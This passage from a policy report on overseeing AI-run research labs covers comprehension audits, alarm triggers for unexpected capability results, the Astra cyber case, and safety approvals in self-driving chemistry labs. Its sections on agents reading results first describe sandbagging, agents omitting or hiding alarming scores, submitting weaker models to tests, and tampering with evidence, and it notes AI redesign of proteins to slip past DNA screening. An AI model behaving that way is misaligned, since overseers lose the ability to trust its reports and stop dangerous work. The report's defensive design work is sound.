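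The unit of the audit is a contribution, a meaningful piece of research for which a person or team is accountable, such as a completed experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset, or a change to how a company trains its models. A contribution can include hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is accountable for all of it, however much of it AI did. In the invented laboratory, the natural choice of contribution is a campaign, and the people accountable for it include the agenda's owner.

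Auditors can do a set number of audits each period. They can choose a contribution because it is important or novel, because people seem to have paid it little attention, to cover every part of the organisation, or at random. After preparing, they may decide that a contribution doesn't need a meeting and write a short report explaining why, unless they chose it at random or to cover every part of the organisation.

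The number of audits follows from the formula for experiments. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many randomly selected audits would find at least one failure:

| Share of contributions that would fail | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

They suggest that 17 audits a quarter would be a modest number, and that a single failure should bring closer scrutiny. But a company where people do not understand 25 per cent of their own work is already in serious trouble. If only 5 per cent of contributions would fail, 17 audits have a 58 per cent chance of finding a failure. At low failure rates, the proposal relies on signs of risk to choose which contributions to audit. The table also assumes that failures are independent and that auditors recognise every failure they audit. If they recognise 60 per cent, even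 the 25 per cent case needs 29 audits.

The audit resembles the oral examination for a doctoral thesis. The auditors prepare without telling the team, then give the team too little notice to study. The meeting has a time limit, such as 90 minutes. Team members may use software, including AI assistants, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. The auditors ask open questions and follow up on the replies. They want to know what the team understood when it approved the work, so team members must say if they learned something afterwards.

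Someone on the team must thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves, and how the research proceeded. The team must also know the findings and their analysis well. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field knows. Different people may answer for different parts.

A fictional example, which the researchers drafted with an AI model, shows why follow-up questions matter. A team has built software that ranks trained models and passes the best to other teams. The team lead explains the scoring well and says that the ranking leaves out runs that stop early. When a colleague is asked to show where the software does this, they find that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A run that crashed could therefore outrank runs that finished, and nobody on the team knows whether this has happened. The team fails, although colleagues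 had reviewed every code change.

In a second fictional case, an engineer reran a benchmark after an odd result and reported only the second run. She cannot justify excluding the first run, but she knows what she did and which causes of the odd result remain possible. Her team passes, with advice to be more rigorous. Judging understanding separately from rigor keeps the audit result a clear measure of understanding and gives teams less reason to hide mistakes, but a team can pass without having done good science.

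The three grades are pass, conditional pass and failure. A conditional pass comes with a deadline for closing a gap in a less important area. After a failure, the company must pause development of the contribution and the release of any system that depends on it, including internal use, until the team shows that it understands the work. After repeated failures, or failures in critical systems, the responsible unit loses its authority to release and must withdraw affected releases. If the meeting does not take place in time, the contribution goes on hold. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force while it decides. Individuals should not face discipline or worse performance reviews.

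Bodkin and colleagues see this automatic pause as the main improvement over existing proposals. A failed audit leads to a pause that the company agreed to beforehand, whereas measures of automation, such as those Chan and colleagues propose, do not show at what value a company should stop.

### What comprehension audits would cost, and the objections

Comprehension audits are still a proposal, and nobody has tried their grading rules. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits, enough for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one failure if one contribution in ten would fail. Two outside auditors would work full-time for about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours between them. The company's staff would work about 150 hours, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access. A failure in the pilot would not oblige the company to stop anything.

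That is about 45 auditor-hours per audit. If the invented laboratory's reviewers did the audits, 17 would take 30 per cent of their hours in a quarter, and 90 would take more hours than they have. Audits might take less time with practice. Outside auditors would free the reviewers from this work, but few people have both the expertise and the independence to do it.

The lower standard for model behaviour largely resolves the objection that the test is impossible because nobody fully understands modern AI models. A harder problem is that auditors may depend on the company for money or access and so avoid unwelcome findings. Bodkin and colleagues recommend that the company not choose its auditors and that a separate board supervise them. But there are only a few leading AI companies, so an auditor who loses one client may have few others.

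Teams could cram or rehearse, though the short notice and follow-up questions make this harder. They could also become scapegoats for a system they cannot control while managers press them to delegate more. The ban on punishing individuals helps, but when a failure stops a release, it will be hard to avoid blaming someone. Competition may push companies to weaken the test over time, and Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest protection would be a law requiring all of them to run it. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, but neither commitment includes testing what staff understand.

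A team can also understand a dangerous experiment fully and still approve it. In the invented laboratory, auditors might ask Ruth Hallam, who owns the software-repair agenda, why a model that finds more than 60 security holes must stop, and what happens if a run crashes before the security test. Good answers would show that she can control the agenda, but not that her limit of 60 is safe.

The pilot could measure how much the audits cost and how often two auditors who grade separately reach the same verdict. The researchers would count agreement in at least 90 per cent of cases as a success. The pilot might not settle whether the method works, because finding few gaps could mean either that the staff understand their work well or that the examination is too easy.

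## Escalating unexpected capability results to people who can decide

Most experiments are never audited, and an audit may come weeks after an experiment has finished. If the experiment gave a model a dangerous ability, agents may by then have built dozens more experiments on that model. Someone with the authority to stop the work needs to hear of such a result within hours.

A capability result is unexpected if a model scores outside the declared range, succeeds for the first time at a task people thought it couldn't do, or shows an ability the experiment wasn't testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a case of the last kind. While OpenAI was testing how well its Astra model could exploit known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws.

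### Setting triggers in advance

The laboratory should set its triggers, the rules for which results go to a person, before the run. People who judge a result after seeing it may explain it away, especially if escalating it would delay their own project.

A numerical forecast makes a trigger easy to calculate. The declaration for the invented repair experiment predicted that the model would find 40 to 60 security holes, centred on 50. The laboratory asks for ranges that should contain nine in ten results. If results follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), such a range extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle, where the standard deviation measures how widely results usually spread:

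standard deviation = 10 ÷ 1.645 = 6.1 holes

trigger = 50 + 3 × 6.1 = 68 holes

The model found 100, more than eight standard deviations above the forecast. The laboratory could not escalate every result above the declared range, because even with perfectly calibrated forecasts, one result in 20, or 250 a week, would land there.

A first success needs a different trigger, because every earlier score is zero. The laboratory can keep a list of tasks that no model of that size has solved and escalate any success on them. The number of attempts matters a great deal, because a model that can solve a task one time in 20 has a 60 per cent chance of failing ten attempts in a row. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for severe risks, accordingly treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound.

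Suspiciously low scores deserve attention too. OpenAI's framework lists sandbagging, where a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use, as a risk that needs more research. Adding a trigger for low scores doubles the number of false alarms.

Some triggers have to be set below the dangerous level because a model's score can rise between tests. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff set "alert thresholds" intended to warn that a model may reach a dangerous level before its next full assessment. Suppose the invented laboratory considers a score of 150 security holes dangerous, tests its best model monthly, and has never seen the score rise by more than 30 in a month. It should set the alert at 120. If the score starts rising by 60 a month, the laboratory has to lower the alert to 90 or test every fortnight.

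According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company gave up prespecified evaluations in 2024 because they might miss emerging risks or be overly conservative, and because its most accurate tests kept changing. These are good objections to a threshold that has to last a year, but weaker ones to a forecast that an agent files a few hours before the result.

### Seven false alarms a week

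If nothing about a model has changed, its score has a 0.135 per cent chance of landing more than three standard deviations above the forecast. With one normally distributed score per experiment, the invented laboratory gets

5,000 × 0.00135 = 6.75

false alarms a week. With four tests per experiment it gets 27. Real forecasts are also less reliable than the formula assumes. If the laboratory estimates each average and standard deviation from only ten earlier runs, the same rule fires about 47 times a week.

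The easiest remedy is to repeat the test. Suppose a repeat confirms the alarm if its result is more than two standard deviations above the forecast, which happens by chance 2.3 per cent of the time. False alarms then fall to about one every six or seven weeks. A real rise of four standard deviations would pass both tests 82 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for the first alone. Repeating the test on the stored model takes an hour or two, or perhaps half a day if the agent has to retrain the model from new random seeds. Retraining shows whether the method reliably produces the ability, but a failure to reproduce it doesn't show that the stored model lacks it, because the ability may have depended on the original seed.

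Repeating a test does not reveal faults in the test itself. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the test material in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 severe V8 flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A check like this can take specialists days or weeks, so it makes sense only for unexpected results that recur when the original test is repeated.

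Statisticians would also correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the chance of a false alarm that the laboratory will tolerate by the number of results. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in a week at 5 per cent means raising the trigger to 4.26 standard deviations. This causes no delay, but the laboratory would catch a real rise of four standard deviations only 40 per cent of the time. That is a poor trade when a false alarm leads to a rerun and a miss could put a dangerous model into wider use. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits only the share of flagged results that are false. But it ranks a whole batch of results together, so in a weekly batch an alarming score from Monday might not be flagged until Sunday.

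A real change can also be too small to detect reliably in any single experiment. Suppose 200 experiments start from a checkpoint that is better than anyone realised, and their scores are on average one standard deviation above the forecast. Only about five would cross the three-deviation line, and people might dismiss those as chance. If the errors are independent, the average of all 200 would be 14 standard errors above the forecast. Software should therefore also check the average for each lineage.

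Severity levels let the laboratory be patient with doubtful results and quick with dangerous ones. The invented laboratory uses three:

| Level | Trigger | False alarms to expect | Who hears, and when | Delay if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A score above the declared range | 250 a week | The agenda's owner, in a weekly summary | An hour or two, while software repeats the test |
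| 2 | More than three standard deviations above the forecast, and more than two on the repeat | One every six or seven weeks | The agenda's owner, the same working day | Up to two working days for dependent experiments |
| 3 | A first success on the list of unsolved tasks, a score above the alert threshold, or any use of the ability outside the sandbox | Too few cases to estimate | The person on call, at once and before any repeat | The whole agenda waits until somebody decides |

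### From the alarm to the decision

At 2.10 a.m. the security test on the repair model returns a score of 100. That is below the alert threshold of 120, so escalation starts at level 1 and moves to level 2 if a repeat test confirms the score. The laboratory follows six steps in order, and an agent may take only some of them alone.

| Step | What happens | What an agent may do alone |
|---|---|---|
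| Hold | The launch software blocks every experiment that uses the model or its outputs | Hold more experiments, but release none |
| Preserve | The storage system makes read-only copies of the model, code, data and logs | Ask for more copies, but delete nothing |
| Rerun | Software repeats the test on the stored model in a locked-down sandbox | Repeat the same test, but not train the model further or try the ability on other targets |
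| Tell | The system contacts the named person with the forecast and both scores | Raise the alarm earlier, but not delay or cancel it |
| Decide | A person resumes, restricts or ends the work by the deadline | Supply analysis if asked |
| Record | That person writes down the decision, the reasons and what would reverse it | Add facts, but not edit the reasons |

The hold comes first because agents launch about 30 experiments an hour and people can easily undo a hold. Reruns are limited because an agent trying to confirm the finding might strengthen the capability or test the model on real software, and either would be a new and more dangerous experiment.

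Ruth Hallam, who owns the repair agenda, knows the work best but also wants it to succeed. She can extend the hold, but only a reviewer from outside the agenda can lift it. If the deadline passes without a decision, the hold stays and the finding goes to a deputy. The next time a similar score appears, a reviewer can use the written reasons to check whether the earlier explanation still applies.

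OpenAI uses a similar default when an agent has probably breached a critical security boundary. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company's monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule applies to a model's actions, however, and OpenAI has announced no equivalent deadline for a surprising test score.

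### What the companies' frameworks require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. All three rely mainly on planned assessments, but they differ in how they treat findings that come up between assessments.

OpenAI's framework covers small updates to a model that bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", as well as agents that the company uses only internally if they substantially advance the frontier. A model that staff fine-tune from a less capable parent ordinarily needs no new safety measures unless there is reason to believe its abilities have grown significantly. The invented repair model would ordinarily be exempt, so any new safety measures would depend on somebody noticing its security score.

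OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of an internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The group can fast-track urgent reports, but the framework sets no time limit for them. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision and may do so without the group. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has analysed publicly. No rule sets how soon after a surprising score the company must make that determination. An internal model's new skill at finding security holes would start the 30-day period only if it raised one of those two risks. In 30 days the invented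 laboratory would launch about 21,000 experiments. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current policy commits Anthropic to delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead, though the company promises to consider pausing in others.

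Google DeepMind comes closest to checking continuously. It assesses various versions of a model as each post-training run finishes to see whether abilities have changed materially, and may add lighter versions of its danger tests. If a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the dangerous level and draw up a response plan. The plan may consist of updating the threshold if they judge that the model is still far from danger. This can be reasonable, but changing a threshold after a model has reached it needs an especially clear record of the reasons.

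Even when Google DeepMind confirms that a model has reached a critical level for misuse, it allows internal use and further training if the model's weights are secure enough, and requires safeguards against misuse only before external release. OpenAI's rule is stricter on paper, since it halts further development at its Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the framework's governance section is thin and Google DeepMind still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

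### Astra in August 2026

OpenAI had to apply its rule when Astra was still in development. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, based on expert assessments and tests over "the past few days". A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

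Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring its reasoning and actions whenever it was used as an agent, including in training. By 18 August the strictest security rules also covered all other cyber-related work. The pause was partial because some Astra training and evaluations met the new requirements. Many other workloads stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment work.

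OpenAI's framework defined the Critical level, but the company had to work out the safeguards after the evidence arrived. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but was still rewriting it on 18 August, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. Whether the partial pause satisfied the rule to halt development depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching Critical and whether the August controls count as the missing safeguards. OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before it formally rated Astra Critical.

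OpenAI gave that rating on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement. Besides the new V8 test, it cited work in which experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system. Astra turned unknown flaws into a web page that could run commands on the computer of anyone who opened it, and found a way for an ordinary user to take full control of the operating system. Two systems are not obviously "many", so the rating involved judgement as well as measurement. OpenAI released the model two days after the rating, with its most advanced cyber abilities open only to a small group of testers at first, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The threshold was still in use in November, when a more specialised model received the same rating, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

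Restrictions were in place or under way within a day of the conclusion, but the earlier steps are not public. OpenAI's posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September do not identify who first raised the results, which test drew attention, or whether a preset threshold was triggered, and they do not mention the Safety Advisory Group or its fast track. "The past few days" could mean two days or six, and an earlier version of Astra may already have had the ability while researchers were using it more freely. Details of the tests might help an attacker, but a dated list of who knew what would be much less sensitive, and outsiders need one to judge how well escalation worked.

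### When an agent reads the result first

OpenAI also did not say in its posts whether a person or an AI system first noticed Astra's scores. In a laboratory run by agents, an agent will usually be the first to read a result, because people won't have time to read them all.

OpenAI's monitoring already has this structure. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to a series of more thorough automated investigators. The system pages people for the most serious alerts.

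An agent that is the first to read a result can fail to report it properly without any bad intent. It may attribute a strange score to measurement error, or leave it out of a summary that is supposed to be about software repair. It could also hide the score deliberately. Anthropic's policy anticipates a stage at which AI systems do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and are also good at manipulating evidence. It recommends that, from that point on, developers carefully consider whether an AI system has tampered with the key evidence.

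If a test for an ability already exists, software outside the agent's sandbox can run it, compare the score with the trigger and send the alarm, so no agent needs to read the result. The software should also pick the models to test from the storage system, because an agent could otherwise submit a weak version and keep a stronger one. Outside scoring doesn't help if the tested model underperforms on purpose.

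Abilities that nobody listed are harder to catch, because spotting them requires reading the logs, and only agents can read all the logs. The laboratory can let agents raise alarms but never close them. It can also use a second agent, built on another company's model, that doesn't see the first agent's explanation. But agents that can raise unlimited alarms could swamp the reviewers. One failure that Reid and colleagues examine in systems of many agents is oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene.

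The hypothetical laboratory therefore ranks the agents' alerts about unlisted abilities, and each week people read the top ten, along with five randomly chosen results that the agents considered normal. At 30 minutes each, the 15 readings take seven and a half hours. Over a year, the random readings would have a 93 per cent chance of catching at least one instance of an omission that affects 1 per cent of results, but they would almost certainly miss a single dangerous model that an agent did not report.

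## Approval and safety practice in self-driving laboratories

Self-driving laboratories need to do more of their safety checks before an experiment starts than computing laboratories do, because a chemical reaction, unlike a stored AI model, continues while reviewers decide what to do. But they have advantages over computing laboratories, since robots are slower than processors and chemists already have safety rules.

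### Why review differs when the experiment is physical

Most self-driving laboratories repeatedly design an experiment, make the samples, test them and analyse the results to inform the next design. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, looks for new materials this way. Robots mix powders, bake them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays. An AI agent then interprets the results and proposes the next round. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that the laboratory works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, while people set the direction and improve the machines.

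That is still slow compared with a computing cluster. In simulations of a chemistry instrument, Liu and colleagues allowed 15 minutes for each measurement, or 672 a week if the instrument runs continuously. At 400 careful reviews a week, the invented laboratory's reviewers could check 60 per cent of the measurements from one such instrument, compared with 8 per cent of the laboratory's computing experiments. Adding agents would not speed up the measurements, because the instrument, the samples and the reagents (the chemicals that go into a reaction) limit the rate.

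Mistakes in a laboratory are more serious than mistakes in software. Engineers can often restore a deleted file from a backup, but mixing two liquids may be impossible to undo, and a spill may injure someone.

Chemistry laboratories also have officials who can refuse to approve a procedure. Since 1990, US workplace rules have required laboratories that use hazardous chemicals to keep a written safety plan, name a responsible officer and state which procedures need approval in advance. Biosafety committees play a similar role in genetic engineering. A reaction proposed by an AI agent can therefore go through an existing approval process, although that process assumes that a person files the plan and runs the experiment.

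### One approval for a whole campaign

A chemistry agent built by Liu and colleagues at the University of Toronto shows how a single approval can cover many measurements. The team wanted to know which of six oxidants, each at four strengths, would produce the most of a particular dye. People prepared the 24 mixtures and four controls by hand in the wells of a plastic plate. The agent then chose which well to measure next, interpreted the result and ranked the oxidants. Each measurement used one injection of a tiny amount of liquid from a well into an instrument that separates and identifies molecules.

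Before the campaign, the researcher described the goal and the agent drafted limits covering the objective, the measurement method, the wells it could use, the volume of each injection and the maximum number of injections. The researcher approved them once, on a single card. A separate switch gave the agent permission to act. The researcher could turn the switch off at any time, and this took effect before the agent next changed anything.

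After that, the agent needed no sign-off. Software on the laboratory server compared each request with the approved limits, and a service on the instrument's computer checked that the instrument was free and the method was on its list. The agent could not approve its own campaign, measure an unregistered sample, go beyond the approved wells or budget, or take the instrument from another user. It also could not delete records, change the history of its own actions or open other people's projects.

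The longest stretch without a message from the researcher was eight hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. Over the whole campaign it obtained usable data from 26 of the 28 wells and flagged the other two as probable sample-transfer failures. The best wells for the second, third and fourth-ranked oxidants gave only about 7 to 8 per cent as much product as the top oxidant. Standard software produced the same overall ranking, and three chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the dye.

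The researcher had asked for every well, so this campaign could not show whether the agent makes good choices when measurements are limited. To test that, the researchers ran 23 simulated campaigns on the stored data, giving the agent each result only when it asked. The agent never found the best well with a limit of one or two injections, but it succeeded in two of three campaigns with a limit of four and in every campaign with a limit of eight or more. In that last group, it typically reached the best well at about the seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, and all the replays used the same plate.

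The injection limit also changed how the agent worked. When it had 28 injections, enough for every well, it went through the plate in order and didn't reach the best well until the 21st injection. This was a single run, but it suggests that a reviewer who sets a generous limit to be safe may get a slower search.

The agent made 11 single injections before the researcher approved the campaign. These did not count towards the campaign's limit, because the switch also allowed the agent to submit single measurements directly. A limit on all of an agent's injections, in any campaign or none, would close this gap in the approval, just as the invented laboratory's scheduler caps the total number of processors its agents hold.

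### Checking instructions before the robot moves

In Toronto, people had already mixed the chemicals, but when an agent writes instructions for a robot to do the mixing, an error can ruin the samples or create a hazard. Coscientist, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published in *Nature* in December 2023, was an early demonstration that a language model could plan a synthesis and send commands to laboratory equipment. According to *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), researchers have since moved from asking whether a model can operate a robot to asking whether a system can catch its own errors before they reach a physical experiment.

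In AutoLabs, a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, a group of AI agents turns a scientist's plain-language description of an experiment into steps for a robot that dispenses, heats and stirs chemicals. *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of check before the robot gets its instructions. In one, a language model goes through a list of common errors, such as choosing the wrong set of vials. In the other, it rereads the whole procedure and corrects it, up to five times. An ordinary program, rather than the model, then translates the finished steps into the robot's file format, because the format is rigid enough for fixed rules to get it right every time.

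A person then reviews the procedure before it runs. Tests of AutoLabs suggest that the value of this review depends heavily on who does it. R&D World reports that an expert engineer working with the system improved the results significantly but still missed some errors, including omitted stirring commands, caps assigned to the wrong plate and a delay that disabled a timed experiment. When users without expertise answered the system's questions, the procedures were less accurate than when it proceeded without their answers.

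The researchers ran 20 configurations of the agents, ten times each, on five experiments of increasing difficulty. On the hard syntheses, the best configurations scored above 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missing and unnecessary steps. If the two kinds of error were equally common, about one step in nine would be missing and one in nine would be unnecessary. Using a model with stronger reasoning reduced errors in chemical amounts by more than 85 per cent on complex tasks, so models newer than those tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025, may do better.

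PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) claims that AutoLabs translated every experiment successfully. R&D World found that the paper reports occasional problems loading the instructions for the hardest experiment. The robot fully carried out only two of the five experiments. A file that loads may still contain the wrong chemistry, so the physical runs are the stronger evidence.

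OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks relied on software checks for a much larger number of experiments. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and Ginkgo's robots in Boston prepared them. The software rejected any design that broke rules on plate layout, controls, number of repeats or allowed volumes. Over six months the system tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates and cut the protein's cost by 40 per cent compared with the best published result.

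Such rules establish that the robots can make a plate, but not that the design is sensible. One of the researchers told Scientific American (*AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*) that when GPT-5 got access to new reagents, it tried to fit in as many as it could. According to the paper, GPT-5 used them sparingly in one round, so its behaviour may have varied between rounds.

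### Who approved what

AutoDNA, built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gives agents the most freedom of the four systems. A user asks for an experiment in plain words, and the agents search the literature, choose reagents, write the instrument code, run the experiment and revise the procedure based on the result. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system stored a one-sentence quotation in 78 short strands of DNA and read it back correctly. This took 162.9 hours, 25 instruments and 9,365 steps, and people only replenished reagents. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (Nakamura, 2026) gives 11,382 operations for the version published in *Nature* in November 2026, and adds that people also maintain the equipment.

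The agents ran about one step a minute for almost seven days, so nobody could have approved each step. Their own checks caught some errors. In a simpler experiment, one agent detected that its code had left out a reagent transfer, which would have run the instruments on empty wells. But Wu and colleagues describe no point at which a person approves a procedure. When a heater was busy, the agents rewrote the experiment to use another instrument, and when a yield was low, they added a new ingredient and raised several concentrations. The Toronto system would have refused a switch to an unapproved method.

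| Laboratory | What people decided | What went ahead on software or agent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (Toronto) | The objective, method, wells, volume and number of injections, in one approval | The choice and order of measurements |
| AutoLabs (PNNL) | The goal, some hardware settings and the finished procedure | The calculations and the robot file |
| AutoDNA (Shanghai) | The request and the stock of reagents | The procedure, the code and later changes to both |
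| OpenAI and Ginkgo (Boston) | The objective, the plate rules and the available reagents | The individual mixtures |

In Shanghai and Boston, people controlled experiments partly through the reagents they stocked. AutoDNA's agents discard any procedure that needs a reagent the laboratory does not have. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 additional reagents, and people bought the ones they could find on the market. A reagent's availability does not show that it is safe, so a laboratory that copies this arrangement should send the list to its safety officer before buying anything.

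The officer also has to consider combinations, since two chemicals that are safe separately can react violently together. Suppose the invented laboratory opens a chemistry room with 40 reagents. They form 780 pairs, few enough for software to check them all and for a chemist to review the doubtful ones. They also form 9,880 sets of three, so the laboratory would have to check larger mixtures as agents propose them.

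Plates make this easier, because one approval can cover dozens of mixtures. The 480 plates in Boston amount to about 18 a week over six months, which the invented laboratory's reviewers could read in nine hours a week at 30 minutes each. Scientific American gives a shorter period, two months, and a higher count, more than 36,000 tests. Even at that pace, the reading would take about 28 hours a week. But each plate held 78 different mixtures, so a reviewer would have 23 seconds for each mixture and would need software to flag the unusual ones.

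### Screening chemicals, DNA and customers

The Toronto checks do not cover chemical hazards, so Liu and colleagues suggest adding El Agente Seguro, a chemical safety agent, to assess those hazards before a person approves the limits. A simple list of banned chemicals would also help. It should identify chemicals by structure, because one substance can have many names, and cover likely products as well as ingredients.

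Current evidence does not support leaving the safety assessment of an experiment to a language model alone. LabSafety Bench, which Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2026, tested 19 models with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. None scored above 70 per cent on identifying hazards, though models released since those tests may do better. For now, a laboratory could let a model raise objections to an experiment but let only a person or a fixed rule declare it safe.

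AI agents have quickly become more skilled at laboratory work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), they matched or exceeded human experts on practical molecular biology tasks, including writing code for a liquid-handling robot. AI companies use the benchmark to look for dangerous abilities, including evading DNA order screening.

Companies that make DNA to order screen orders by comparing each sequence with known pathogen and toxin sequences, and by checking who the customer is. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the screening software often missed them. After the developers updated the software, it caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work.

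When a laboratory makes its own DNA, no supplier screens the sequence. AutoDNA's strands were eight letters long, far too short to carry a gene. A laboratory with a more capable machine would need to screen sequences itself before making them. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for institutions with federal research funding to use only DNA suppliers and synthesis machines with robust screening and customer checks.

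Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston is a cloud laboratory, which runs experiments that customers submit remotely. Its operator is well placed to check customers because it controls the robots and can refuse to run a job. When the customer is an AI agent, the operator should ask which person or institution is responsible for it. The Toronto system already records every agent action under the name of a signed-in researcher and gives the agent access only to that person's projects. A customer could still split a dangerous project between two cloud laboratories so that neither operator sees the whole project.

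### Stopping a robot

The Toronto system has two stop buttons besides the switch. One cancels the agent's current action. The other, an emergency stop, revokes the agent's permission to act, refuses new measurements and prevents the agent from resuming until a person releases it. Neither button interrupts an injection that the instrument has already started. The researchers did not use either button during the campaign, so the buttons remain untested in a real emergency.

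Letting a measurement of a few minutes finish does little harm, but the mixtures in Toronto reacted for 16 hours before people ended the reactions by adding another chemical by hand. If a robot had been running that stage, a button that only stopped the robot would have left the chemicals reacting. Each experiment therefore needs its own shutdown procedure. For some reactions it may be safest to turn off the heat but keep stirring, and the person who approves the experiment should know this in advance.

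Physical interlocks are the last safeguard. They block dangerous actions whatever the software commands, for example by cutting power to a robot arm when somebody opens its enclosure. Liu and colleagues leave interlocks under the laboratory's control, not the agent's. Cameras can also help. Chemist Eye, a system they cite, monitors safety with an AI model that interprets images. But a camera system can misread a scene, so it cannot replace an interlock.

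According to Sisson, when a rack jams, a sample spills or a powder runs out at night at the A-Lab, the robots halt and a graduate student gets an email and a message. The student looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem from bed. Halting by default is sound practice, but a student at home cannot clean up a spill, so anything that could spread or ignite needs an automatic response.

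These mishaps and the failed sample transfers in Toronto were minor. They are weak evidence of how often serious accidents happen, because researchers usually write papers about campaigns that worked, and a near miss that damaged nothing has no obvious place in one. The A-Lab's best-known failure concerned its claim, in a 2023 *Nature* paper, to have made dozens of new materials. The paper needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

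### What carries over to computing experiments

A computing laboratory could adopt the Toronto approval almost unchanged. The owner of a software-repair campaign would approve the objective, method, datasets and GPU-hours on one card, and a separate switch would let the agent start work. The laboratory could also adopt AutoLabs' division of labour. The agent would write its plan in a restricted format, and a fixed program would turn the plan into a cluster job, so the agent would never write the launch command itself.

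The replays may be the most useful practice to copy. Before giving a new agent any processors, the invented laboratory could give it last month's stored results one at a time, as it asks for them, and check whether it stays within its limits and stops when it should. A replay uses few resources and endangers nothing, but it can only return results already obtained, so it would not show how the agent reacts to a new capability.

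Control through the stockroom transfers less well to computational experiments. Reagents run out, so a person comes into the lab every few days and may notice something wrong, but an agent can read the same dataset 1,000 times without using it up. A compute budget that expires creates a similar check only if the person who renews it looks at what the agent has been doing.

Chemical hazards are also easier to list beforehand. A chemist can usually tell from the ingredients that a mixture might catch fire, but in the invented example, the repair model's skill at finding security holes became clear only when the finished model was tested. Computing laboratories can stop work more easily, since a paused training run can wait a week for a decision and then resume from the same point.

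## Testing whether the review works

A laboratory can follow every step of its review procedure and still approve dangerous experiments. Counting completed reviews doesn't reveal this, because the count includes reviews that approved bad proposals. The laboratory can test its review by planting known faults, tracing later defects back to the review they passed, and rehearsing deliberate sabotage.

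### Planting known faults

A seeded fault is a known bad proposal that the laboratory slips into the approval queue to see whether reviewers stop it. Reid and colleagues suggest inventing such cases or replaying old ones, including near misses. The right answer to an invented case is known from the start, but for an old case somebody first has to work it out, with as much time and help as they need. The laboratory then compares the right answer with what reviewers decide at their normal pace.

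In the invented laboratory, a small team outside the research groups plants 40 bad proposals over a quarter. One of them asks to train a repair model on working exploits but labels the data as corrected programs. Reviewers stop 32 of the 40:

catch rate = 32 ÷ 40 = 80 per cent

standard error = √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 40) = 6.3 percentage points

95 per cent interval = 80 ± 1.96 × 6.3 = 68 to 92 per cent

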